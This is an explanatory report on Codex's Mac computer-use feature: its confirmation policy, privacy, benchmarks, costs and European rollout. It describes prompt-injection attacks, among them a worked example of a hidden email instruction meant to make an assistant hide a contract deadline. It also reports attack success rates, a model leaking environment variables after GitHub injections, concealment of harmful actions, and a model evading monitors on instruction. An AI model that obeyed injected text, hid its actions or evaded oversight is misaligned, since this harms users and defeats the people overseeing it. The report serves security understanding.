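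OpenAI can control plugins more precisely than computer use. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always requires approval for a connected tool that its developer has labelled as destructive. A calendar plugin, for example, might have a separate tool for deleting an event, which the developer can label. Computer use presses both Cancel and Delete with the same `click` tool, so the developer can't label one without the other, and OpenAI relies on the model to work out what each button does.

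### The confirmation policy

The policy is part of the instruction file in the plugin that Kuriyama examined in May 2026. It has four levels and covers actions in a graphical interface, such as clicking, typing and opening web pages, but not ordinary terminal commands.

| Level | What Codex must do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The user must act | Hand over to the user or find an alternative | Submitting a new password; getting past a paywall or a browser's "site not secure" warning |
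| Always confirm | Ask just before the action, even if the user has already approved it | Deleting data; sending messages; making payments; installing software; solving CAPTCHAs; changing security settings |
| Prior approval suffices | Go ahead if the user's initial request allowed it, otherwise ask | Logging in; uploading or renaming files; sending sensitive data |
| No confirmation | Go ahead | Dismissing cookie banners; accepting terms while creating an account; downloading files; anything the policy doesn't list |

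Codex may therefore download a program without asking but must ask before running it. It must also ask before liking a social media post, but it may accept a website's terms of service for a new account without asking.

The last entry in the table matters most, because any action that OpenAI didn't list needs no confirmation. For example, Codex could apparently overwrite the figures in a private spreadsheet without asking, because that doesn't delete a file, send anything to anyone or change a setting. The user might not notice a mistake for months.

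The policy treats what the user types as a valid instruction. Text from other sources, such as a web page, a PDF or an email pasted into the chat, never counts as permission. A vague request such as "reply to all emails" doesn't count as approval for every risky step it might involve. When Codex asks for confirmation, it has to explain what could go wrong and how. It should also prepare as much as it can before asking, and avoid asking twice about the same risk.

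A user might ask Codex to fill in a warranty claim for a broken kettle on the manufacturer's website, where the form requires a phone number and a copy of the receipt. The user could make a brief request or specify the website, phone number and receipt file.

| Step | Brief request | Detailed request |
|---|---|---|
| Open the site and dismiss the cookie banner | No question | No question |
| Log in to the user's account there | No question | No question |
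| Type the phone number | Codex asks | No question |
| Upload the receipt | Codex asks | No question |
| Submit the claim | Codex asks | Codex asks |

Codex doesn't ask before logging in because a request to go to a site implies consent to log in there. If the site redirected to another company's login page, Codex would have to ask.

The phone number is sensitive data, and under the policy, typing it into a form counts as sending it. A web page can transmit what someone types before they press Submit, so asking for confirmation at that point could be too late. Prior approval is enough only if the user has specified both the data and its destination. Uploading the receipt needs approval, and if the receipt shows a home address, it also needs approval as sensitive data. Submitting the form counts as sending a message to another party, which always requires confirmation.

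If the page also included a claim that the customer had agreed to provide a passport number, Codex would have to treat the claim as untrusted and tell the user about it.

These rules are hard to reconcile with Liu's Amazon refund, because Codex wrote to customer service while Liu was away. Liu may have used a version with different rules, or the model may not have followed them.

### How well models follow the policy

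OpenAI already used confirmation prompts in Operator, its earlier browser agent. The *Operator System Card* describes them alongside refusals of high-risk tasks and monitoring for threats. OpenAI originally trained a single confirmation policy into its models. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that this method changed with GPT-5.4, the current model when background computer use launched. OpenAI trained that model to follow both OpenAI's rules for high-risk actions and a policy supplied as text. OpenAI can change the text without retraining the model, and developers can write their own version. The same method would let users make the rules stricter, but OpenAI didn't offer that option at the time.

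In OpenAI's tests of confirmations during computer use, GPT-5.4 scored 1.00 for financial transactions, 1.00 for high-stakes communication and 0.94 for other cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 scores of 1.00, 0.98 and 0.94 in the same categories. If these scores are shares of cases handled correctly, both models got about 6% of the other cases wrong. OpenAI doesn't report how many cases it tested or how many of the errors were failures to ask for confirmation.

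The GPT-6 Astra card reports a more informative test, because OpenAI ran the same tasks with and without the policy. The models worked in realistic email, messaging, sales and project-management apps. OpenAI made the tasks difficult with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but every task had a safe solution. The table shows how often the models caused unintended harm, such as disclosing data or buying something without authorisation.

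| Model and outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, any harmful outcome | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The written policy more than halved the harm that GPT-5.6 Sol caused. It made much less difference to GPT-6 Astra, which leaked data slightly more often with the policy (4.5%) than without it (4.3%). Astra without the policy did better than Sol with it, so most of the improvement came from the model. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so everyday rates should be lower. OpenAI tested the models in its own environments, not through the Mac plugin.

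### Instructions hidden in pages and messages

Prompt injection is text in a page, message or file written to make a model follow someone else's instructions. It works because a model receives its instructions and the material it is working on in the same form. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) describes this mixing as unavoidable in AI agents.

For example, a user might ask Codex to summarise the unread messages in Mail. One is a marketing email containing an instruction for AI assistants to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If Codex follows it, the user gets a normal-looking summary and may miss the deadline. The attacker can do this by sending an email, without any access to the Mac.

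Computer use exposes Codex to many sources of such text, including chat messages, shared documents, advertisements and product reviews. The accessibility tree can include off-screen text, so the user may not see everything the model reads.

An attack is more damaging when the user is already signed in to accounts on the Mac. An attacker who wants to send a message as the user would normally need the user's password, but if Codex is working in a browser where the user is signed in, the attacker only has to influence Codex. OpenAI warns that websites may treat Codex's clicks and form submissions as the user's own, so it advises users to review them.

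OpenAI gives developers much stricter advice for programs they build themselves. It tells them to run computer use in an isolated container without personal files or credentials. For internet tasks, it recommends a virtual machine or network rules that allow only the necessary sites. Users of background computer use can't follow this advice, because the feature works on their own desktop.

### How often attacks succeed

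No published study appears to have tested Codex's computer use on the Mac against prompt injection. The available studies tested other parts of Codex, OpenAI's models outside the product, or similar agents.

The most direct test of Codex, reported in *Beyond the Payload* (2026), used files instead of screens. Researchers planted attacks in the configuration and test files of software projects, then asked coding agents to do routine work. They ran each combination of agent, task and wording about 40 times. With the study's baseline wording, attacks on Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded in 31.0% of runs when the task was to prepare a project and 51.3% when it was to run the tests. With GPT-5.5, the rates were 25.0% and 45.0%. When running the tests, Codex with GPT-5.5 alerted the user in only 2.5% of runs.

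The researchers also ran GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, another coding program, where the attack on the test task succeeded in 11.8% of runs, compared with 51.3% in Codex. The software around a model can therefore greatly affect how often attacks succeed, so a model's system card score may be a poor guide to the security of the Mac plugin.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on agents that use a screen. It reports on a public competition, sponsored by AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The OpenAI models were from the GPT-5 family. In the eight of 41 scenarios that involved computer use, the models received screenshots of simple web pages, such as a booking system, and responded with mouse and keyboard actions. The attackers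 could place text only where an outsider might plausibly control it, such as in an advertisement or a sidebar.

Attacks succeeded in 3.13% of attempts in the computer-use scenarios, with rates of 16.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model carried out the harmful action and concealed it in its reply. Such concealment is especially relevant to background use, where the user may read only the final summary.

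The percentages don't predict how often real attacks succeed. The competitors could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually don't have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn. But a real agent may read thousands of outside texts a day, and an attacker can try many times.

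According to Anthropic figures reported by Superalign, attacks on a Claude agent using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200 when Anthropic's additional safeguards were off. With the safeguards on, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%. Attacks on a Claude coding agent limited to terminal tools never succeeded in 200 attempts. The model, Claude Opus 4.6, is now several generations old, but the gap suggests that an agent using a graphical interface is much harder to defend than one restricted to a terminal.

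Another test, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), used a Mac environment. It adapted its attacks to each agent and placed them in the material the agent had to work with. Attempts to steal data succeeded in 25.0% to 62.5% of cases, depending on the model, and attempts to install malware succeeded in at most 20%. Claude Code and OpenClaw resisted best, which the researchers attribute to defences in the software around the model. The OpenAI models in this test ran through OpenAI's toolkit for developers, not Codex.

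### OpenAI's own injection tests

OpenAI's published prompt injection tests for the models available around the launch didn't involve screens. GPT-5.4 scored 0.998 against attacks through connected services such as email, and 0.978 against those through function calls. OpenAI took both tests from the same data it had used for training, and cautions that they don't show how the model would handle new attacks. For GPT-5.5, it reported only the connected services score, which was 0.963.

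By August, OpenAI was using GPT-Red, an AI attacker it had trained to find successful injections. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, attacks hidden in material the agent processed succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. OpenAI reports that the success rate of such attacks fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, or about one attack in 500.

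OpenAI also had an outside company, Gray Swan, test both models with 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions. The attacks covered coding, connected tools and computer use. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra, which had safeguards enabled. The text of OpenAI's card doesn't give a separate figure for computer use.

The newer model is clearly harder to manipulate, but a model that resists one set of attacks may not resist another. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest failure rate of the three GPT-5.6 models against GPT-Red. When researchers tried 43 real attacks from GitHub on five models, Luna was the only one that complied with any.

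### Documented attacks and incidents

There appears to be no well-documented public case of an attacker taking over Codex through the window of a Mac app. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful attacker can hide the attack from the user.

However, people are already attacking coding agents. The 43 GitHub attacks come from *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of hidden text addressed to AI. Some were in OpenAI's public Codex project. The researchers replayed each attack once per model with simulated tools, and Luna complied with eight. In one case it contacted the attacker's web address and printed the computer's environment variables, which often contain passwords or access keys. The other four models resisted, sometimes pointing out the attack while completing the legitimate task.

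The researchers found that removing HTML comments, which browsers don't display, would have stopped every attack. A computer-use agent looking at the rendered page normally wouldn't receive those comments, so an attacker would have to put the text somewhere the screenshot or accessibility tree includes it.

The GPT-6 Astra card also discusses an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The incident arose from tests on difficult hacking problems, not from computer use on a customer's Mac.

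With Astra, OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever customers' agents use tools. This could catch some harmful actions that the model's training and the confirmation policy miss. But the same card reports that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers instructed it to, so the added monitoring may miss some harmful actions too.

### Screenshots and privacy

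Codex must send a window's contents to the model to interpret them. OpenAI tells users to assume that Codex may process anything visible in the target app, along with web pages and files opened there. In Mail, this can include names, addresses and messages from people who have never used Codex.

Codex can read an approved app in the background, so covering the app's window doesn't keep it private. OpenAI advises users to close sensitive apps unless the task needs them. Refusing to approve an app should also keep Codex out of it.

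The `list_apps` tool may give the model the names of apps the user hasn't approved. Its description doesn't mention approval, and Kuriyama's list included the password manager 1Password. The list could therefore reveal which banking or health apps a person uses, even if the model can't see inside them.

OpenAI applies the user's ChatGPT data controls to everything Codex processes, including computer-use screenshots. These controls let users choose whether OpenAI may train its models on their content. They don't stop Codex from sending screenshots, because the feature needs them to work. OpenAI's computer-use documentation doesn't give a separate retention period for the screenshots.

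### Controls for organisations

A company may not want each employee to decide which apps an agent can use. OpenAI lets administrators manage Codex's configuration centrally, including the limits on files, commands and network access. Those limits don't restrict what Codex clicks in other apps, so a strict company-wide sandbox wouldn't stop it from sending an email through an approved mail program.

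According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, members of managed workspaces can't choose "Always allow" for actions in connected services, such as an online calendar. The document calls these services "apps", but they aren't programs on the Mac. OpenAI's May documentation for computer use describes no equivalent restriction on Mac apps.

Companies that manage their employees' Macs can also use Apple's device-management settings to deny Codex the Accessibility permission, which should prevent it from controlling any app. But this rules out the app testing that their developers may need.

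### When approval becomes routine

OpenAI asks users to do much of the safety work. It advises them to give Codex one clear app or task at a time, read each permission request, and reserve "Always allow" for apps they trust Codex to use automatically. It also advises them to avoid tasks that involve secrets unless they can approve each step, and to cancel if Codex starts working in the wrong window. Users can stop a task at any time.

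Critics object that people stop reading requests when they see too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompts didn't give users enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run a setup script doesn't show what the script does.

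OpenAI researchers Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that users approve commands they don't fully understand, out of fatigue or a lack of expertise. Some users switch to full access to avoid the interruptions. Within OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had told Codex to allow every command beginning with "python", which lets it run almost any Python program.

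OpenAI responded with Auto-review, in which a separate agent decides whether Codex may do something outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. Without Auto-review, Codex would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the rejected actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

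In tests with artificial cases, Auto-review blocked 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. It blocked 90.3% of cases in which an agent overstepped with no attacker involved. OpenAI's testers still found ways to mislead it, and the company doesn't present it as a guarantee.

Auto-review may add little protection during computer use, because OpenAI describes it as a check on actions that cross the sandbox boundary. A click in an approved app doesn't cross that boundary in the usual way, and OpenAI hasn't said whether auto-review covers such clicks.

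Michael and Roesner examined Codex and four other commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found that these products tend towards one of two extremes: frequent questions that give users control but demand a lot of attention, or automatic decisions that users can't easily inspect or influence. Codex asked the user by default and also appeared to use automatic review.

Most of this evidence concerns shell commands, which can be numerous and hard to read. A request to use Calculator is much easier to understand, and Codex asks only once if the user chooses "Always allow", so fatigue may be a smaller problem for app approvals. But that one easy decision can cover every future task in the app, including tasks the user hasn't thought of.

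Under the confirmation policy, Codex avoids some of this by asking about particular actions when they matter. But *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the evidence someone needs to answer well may not be in the action they are approving. Suppose Codex asks to upload a file called "meeting notes" to a client's website. The request looks reasonable, but an hour earlier Codex copied confidential prices into the notes from another app. The user would have to know about that step to see the problem.

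*Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approval as evidence of trust, because users may approve out of habit, fatigue or the need to get on with work. The researchers suggest that each request show whether the user could undo the action, with stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse. The May version of OpenAI's policy requires Codex to explain the risk, but not whether the user can recover. TechFinitive's reviewer said "Not a chance" to the most permissive option, which would give ChatGPT full access and let it run any app it liked.

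## How well it works

In standard tests, OpenAI's models now complete most short computer tasks and a smaller share of tasks that would take a person an hour or more. These tests run on Linux machines with no user present, so they measure the models, not the Mac feature. Evidence about the feature itself comes from a few users' accounts.

### The model, the plugin and the product

If Codex fails to save a reminder, the model may have chosen the wrong button. Or it may have chosen the right one, but the Reminders app ignored the plugin's click. Codex may also have stopped before the click because it was waiting for the user to approve the app. A better model would fix only the first of these problems.

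Benchmarks mostly reveal the model's mistakes rather than the Mac plugin's, because testers connect the model to a test machine through other software. That software can still change the score considerably. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, rose from 64.7% to 74.0% on the OSWorld-Verified benchmark when a new setting let it receive screenshots at their original resolution.

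A model could do better in Codex than in a benchmark because the plugin gives it a list of named controls, or worse because an app on a real Mac may discard a click sent to a background window.

### How OSWorld-Verified scores a task

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, first released in April 2024, is a set of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Testers may leave out eight that need manual setup. Each task runs in a virtual machine. A script prepares the machine, the agent tries to carry out an instruction, and a second script checks the result.

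In one task, the agent has to copy a screenshot from the desktop into a document at the text cursor. The setup script opens the document in LibreOffice Writer, a free word processor, and presses the Down key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line. In early versions, the script sometimes pressed the keys before Writer had finished loading, so the cursor was in the wrong place before the agent started.

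XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes a repaired version made in response to such problems. About ten people spent two months on roughly 300 reported faults. Some websites had changed or started to block automated visitors. Some tasks had more than one right answer. For example, an agent asked to double-space two paragraphs may or may not change the empty line between them, and the grader should accept either result.

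The second script checks only the final state, so an agent gets full marks however it reached the result. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that agents can complete many OSWorld tasks by using the terminal and writing Python scripts. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily show that a model is good at clicking.

### Scores since the launch

GPT-5.4, the model at launch, scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 47.3% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI compared GPT-5.4's score with a human score of 72.4% and said the model had surpassed human performance.

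The human score comes from the original OSWorld study, which predates the repairs to the test, so the people and GPT-5.4 took different versions. The model's 2.6-point lead is therefore weak evidence that it does better than people. GPT-5.4 also failed one task in four.

OpenAI's announcement also includes results from a customer that used GPT-5.4 on about 30,000 websites for property taxes and homeowners' associations. The model succeeded on the first attempt 95% of the time, compared with 73% to 79% for earlier computer-use models, and finished about three times as fast. OpenAI chose which customers to quote, but a result from this many sites is more informative than a single demonstration.

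Other models soon passed GPT-5.4. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 78.7%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 at 85.0%. By August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces results that the OSWorld team verified, showed Fable 5 at 86.0% and a system called Intelligence-Indeed Agent in the lead at 90.2%. Scores this high leave little room for the test to measure differences between the strongest models.

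### Longer tasks

*OSWorld2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaced the short tasks with 108 long ones, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files a reimbursement claim in an expenses system, and in another it fills out an application connected with a student visa. The tasks need about 318 tool calls on average, compared with about 30 in the first OSWorld, according to Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*, a page that tracks published scores.

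Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes two scores, both based on checkpoints within each task. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The full-completion score counts only tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. An agent that fills in an expense claim correctly but attaches the wrong receipt might pass 26 of 27 checkpoints. It would get most of the partial credit but none for completion, and the employee would still have to correct the claim.

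The best agent in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks, down from 83.4% on the older test. The tasks' greater length alone could explain much of the drop. An agent with an 83.4% chance of completing each older task would complete ten in a row only about 16% of the time.

The errors also differ from those in short tasks. *OSWorld2.0* reports that agents lost track of the user's conditions, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. They seldom failed because they couldn't work the interface. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of tasks whether it could take 150, 300 or 500 steps, so running out of steps wasn't its main problem.

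Newer models do much better. The figures below are from Steel.dev's list in late November 2026.

| Model | Partial score | Full completion | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not listed | OpenAI, offline tasks only |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.5% | Not listed | OpenAI, offline tasks only |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | Not listed | Google, offline tasks only, best of three runs |
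| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | A co-author of the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | A co-author of the benchmark |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark's authors |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | The benchmark's authors |

The order near the top is unreliable. Snorkel AI, the co-author in the table, helped build the benchmark. Its *OSWorld 2.0* page gives Claude Opus 5 a full-completion score of 44.33%, also at maximum effort, 13 points above the figure in Steel.dev's list. The benchmark has had more than one release, so a change in the tasks or grading may explain the difference. On Snorkel's page, the same model also completed more tasks at its "high" setting (36.89%) than at the next one up (33.33%). A gap of three or four points between two models may therefore mean very little.

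The models' progress over the year is much clearer than their ranking. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 27.3%, while GPT-6 Astra has a higher partial score than either. Even the models with the highest completion rates make at least one error on more than half of the long tasks.

### What the benchmarks leave out

OSWorld uses Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and mostly open-source programs, so it doesn't include Finder, Notes, System Settings or Mac apps with incomplete accessibility trees. Epoch AI doesn't consider the choice of operating system a big problem, because some evidence suggests that skills carry over between systems. AI companies may also train their models more on popular systems, in which case OSWorld would understate what the models can do on those systems.

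That argument applies to the model's skill with menus and windows but not to working in the background, because the agent in OSWorld has the virtual machine to itself. It can take the pointer and bring any window to the front without lowering its score. Nobody is typing an email at the same time, and no second agent is changing the clipboard.

A useful benchmark for Codex on the Mac would also have to check whether the agent disrupted the user's own work. An agent that added the right reminder but sent three of the user's key presses to the wrong window would pass a check like OSWorld's, even though background computer use is supposed to avoid such interference. Cua's tests of its own driver already check for disruption to the pointer, focus and window order, but they don't measure whether a model can finish a long task. The security study *DTap* included a Mac environment, where it measured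 resistance to attacks.

### Structured data compared with screenshots

Codex reads both the accessibility tree and a picture, but models can get good results without the tree. Fable 5 scored 86.0% in Yutori's separate ranking of models that had no accessibility tree and couldn't act through code.

The closest comparison on long tasks is *StateAct* (2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0. Its main agent uses code to read and change the files, web page structure and application data behind the screen. It calls a second agent only when it needs one to look at the screen and click, which happened in 28 of the 108 tasks.

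| How Claude Opus 4.8 worked | Partial score | Full completion |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 45.9% | Not given |
| Screenshots only | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Code, with clicking where needed | 61.6% | 26.9% |

Combining code and screenshots worked best, and code alone did worse than screenshots alone. This supports Codex's general approach of using structured data first and screenshots where that fails. But *StateAct* didn't test accessibility data, and some of the gain probably came from other improvements it added, including a check for missing or unsaved results before the agent finishes. A direct test would run Codex's own plugin twice on the same tasks, once with the accessibility tree hidden from the model.

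Codex still needs the screenshot when it has to click at a point, for example on a drawing canvas. The models have become much better at this. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right control in a screenshot, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 92.7% for that model and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What reviewers found on the Mac

Furno (2026), in *OpenAI active le contrôle de l'ordinateur en Europe*, describes computer use as the feature that should turn Codex from a software development specialist into a tool for everything. Viticci's tests for MacStories, from the day after the April release, reflect that goal more closely than any benchmark because they used a person's own apps and accounts.

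Only Codex finished the music test, in which Viticci asked for the latest album by "the weird masked band from Quebec." Codex and Perplexity's Personal Computer both searched the web and identified the band as Angine de Poitrine, so the difference was in how they controlled the Mac.

For the summary from three apps, Codex scrolled and clicked through selected Slack channels, Viticci's timeline in the social media app Ivory, and articles in the news reader Unread, then wrote one report. Viticci admitted that he could have scrolled through the apps by hand, but he liked that Codex did it in the background. In the article, he doesn't say whether the report missed anything important, which is the most likely fault in a summary of this kind.

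In the longest test, Codex worked on a skill that Viticci was developing to build shortcuts for Apple's Shortcuts app from plain-language requests. It used the skill to create shortcut files, opened them from Finder and installed them. It then opened each shortcut in the app, looked for errors and used any it found to improve the skill's instructions. When Viticci wrote the review, Codex had installed dozens of shortcuts and was still working after six hours.

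Six hours is a long time for an agent to stay on task, and few people would want to do such repetitive work by hand. But Viticci doesn't report how many shortcuts worked, how often Codex clicked the wrong thing, or how much of the usage allowance the run used.

One reviewer ran these trials in a single day and tried each task once. Viticci had also previewed Sky and admired it, and calls Codex's computer use the best of any agent tested. Hall's months of daily use and Liu's refund from Amazon are further evidence that people get real work done with the feature. Neither counted failures, so a new user can't estimate from any of these accounts how often the feature fails.

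### Speed and cost

Viticci found Codex slower than a skilled person who knows the app, but faster than Sky, which had run on Anthropic's Claude models. Even GPT-5.4, which Viticci called "kind of slow", was faster than Sky. Codex's fast mode and the smaller Spark model were faster still. Viticci gives no times.

Most of the delay in computer use comes from the model. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) measured where agents spent their time on the original OSWorld benchmark. Agents took tens of minutes on tasks that people finish in a few, mainly because they called large models to plan and to review what had happened.

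This limits how much a faster app or plugin can help, but a faster model helps a lot. OpenAI says fast mode made GPT-5.4 produce text up to 1.5 times as fast. If the model's output took eight minutes of a ten-minute task, fast mode could cut the total to a little over seven minutes. Apps wouldn't respond any faster.

By the time of GPT-6 Astra, agents were no longer always slower than people. OpenAI estimates that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75, compared with a human median of about 96 minutes (1.6 hours). The comparison is rough because OpenAI simulated the times and used only the offline tasks, and because Astra left some of the work undone or wrong. Finding and fixing one mistake could take a person much of the time saved.

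When OpenAI released Astra, it also updated the software around the model in Codex. With both changes, Codex finished tasks on Mind2Web, a benchmark of website tasks, 1.9 times as fast as it had with Sol. This is one of the few published speed figures for Codex itself, but it comes from web tasks and doesn't separate the effect of the new software from that of the new model.

Long tasks can be expensive. Steel.dev puts the cost of running GPT-5.5 through all 108 tasks at about $2,750, or $25 per task. The model fully completed only about 14, so each fully completed task cost almost $200. For Claude Opus 4.8, *StateAct* reduced the cost per task from about $72 with screenshots alone to $7.80, and the cost per completed task from about $350 to $29. Using code wherever possible, as newer versions of Codex do, may therefore reduce costs far more than it improves accuracy.

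Developers who pay by the token, the unit in which models process text, are charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Astra, compared with $2.50 and $15 for GPT-5.4 at its release. Codex users don't pay these prices directly, because Astra counts towards their plan's usage allowance. They are more likely to notice the allowance running out early after several long desktop tasks.

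### Rivals on the Mac

In April 2026, Codex and Claude differed mainly as products, since Claude still took over the user's screen. According to MacStories, the Claude app and Perplexity's Personal Computer relied on screen recordings, simulated clicks and some AppleScript. Viticci judged Codex more precise than both, but the article describes a side-by-side test only with Perplexity's agent.

By late 2026, Anthropic also described Claude as working in background windows, which removed OpenAI's clearest advantage over Anthropic. Viticci's tests from the spring don't show whether Claude does this as smoothly as Codex.

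The companies' models also have similar scores. On the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra reached a partial score of 72.6% in OpenAI's run, and Claude Opus 5 reached 70.2% in the benchmark team's run. In Snorkel's runs, Opus 5 scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's 77.9% for Fable 5.1 is higher than any of these, but Anthropic had changed the tasks and grading.

OpenAI reports a larger lead for Astra in avoiding harm. It designed a test using computer tasks that were likely to provoke misbehaviour, and gave every model the same general-purpose control software. It reports harmful outcomes in 2.4% of cases for Astra, 9.5% for Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Opus 5 and 22.0% for its own GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran the test without the confirmation policy and automatic review that Codex normally adds.

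OpenAI and Anthropic both released newer models in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better computer use with fewer output tokens, which should make long tasks cheaper. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises output up to 30% faster than the previous versions, and announces an optional fast mode at twice the price. Steel.dev's late-November list did not yet include any of these models.

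## The staged rollout in Europe, the UK and on Windows

OpenAI released computer use on the Mac on 16 April 2026 and on Windows on 29 May. Users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland got both versions on 16 June. The Windows version takes over the pointer and the front window, so only Mac users can keep working while Codex uses their computer.

### The dates

| Date in 2026 | Release | EEA, UK and Switzerland |
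|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Computer use on the Mac | Excluded |
| 21 May | Locked use on the Mac | Excluded |
| 29 May | Computer use on Windows | Excluded |
| 16 June | Computer use in Europe, on both systems | Included |
| 18 June | Record & Replay on the Mac | Excluded |
| 9 July | ChatGPT desktop app, which absorbed the Codex app | Included |
| 13 August | Computer History on the Mac | Excluded |
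| 20 August | Computer History in Europe | Included |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), which omit the June release of computer use in Europe. OpenAI announced that release in its changelog, and *Now in Europe*, a post on OpenAI's forum, reproduces the changelog entry. Vaughan's *Codex CLI in Europe* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex can now watch you work once and repeat the task* both give the date as 16 June.

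In April, OpenAI promised computer use to "EU and UK users soon", and they got it 61 days later. OpenAI's documentation excluded a wider area. It listed Switzerland and the EEA, which includes Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway as well as the EU. Someone in Oslo or Zurich who read only the announcement could have expected the feature immediately. OpenAI was inconsistent again in June, when its release notes excluded the "European Union" from Record & Replay but its forum post, *Introducing Record & Replay*, excluded the whole EEA.

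The June release also brought Europe the Chrome extension, memories, and Chronicle, an experimental feature that built memories from recent screen content. Locked use isn't in the changelog entry, but it presumably became available at the same time, because OpenAI had tied it to the regional limits on computer use.

OpenAI first released computer use on Windows for Windows 11, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Computer Use to Codex App on Windows*. Enterprise customers did not get it until 11 June, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), in an update that also let administrators control which Windows apps Codex could use. On 3 September OpenAI added rules that allow or block particular apps on both Windows and the Mac, so an employee's access now depends on the employer as well as the country.

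By the end of October, computer use was available on Macs and Windows PCs in all these regions. The Linux app, in public preview since 14 August, could operate a browser but not other desktop apps. OpenAI had not announced Record & Replay for Europe in its release notes, although the feature could have arrived without an entry, as computer use did.

While they waited, people in the excluded regions could use third-party drivers with similar functions, such as Cua Driver or the community plugin for Windows that *Codex Computer Use on Windows* describes.

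### Why Europe waited

OpenAI gave no reason for the delay anywhere in its announcement, documentation, release notes or June changelog entry, so any account of its motives is inference.

The delay doesn't look like an ordinary gradual release. When OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT's memory on 4 June, it started with paying users in the US and left other countries for later, whereas it withheld computer use specifically from the EEA, the UK and Switzerland. A fault in the Mac version is also an unlikely cause, because OpenAI withheld the Windows version from the same places and later released both versions there on the same day.

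Another article titled *Codex Computer Use on Windows*, written before the June release, calls the restriction "regulatory rather than technical" and points to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It cites no source for this, but the explanation is plausible.

The GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis for handling personal data and sets stricter conditions for sensitive information such as health records. Before starting work that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the company must assess those risks. The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and Switzerland has a similar law.

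Suppose a user in Germany asks Codex to summarise the messages in Mail, and one is from a colleague about a medical operation. The user has agreed to let OpenAI process the window's contents, but the colleague hasn't. OpenAI would need to decide which legal basis covers the colleague's message, how long to keep the screenshot and who can see it. Answering these questions could take a company's lawyers weeks, even if the product didn't need to change.

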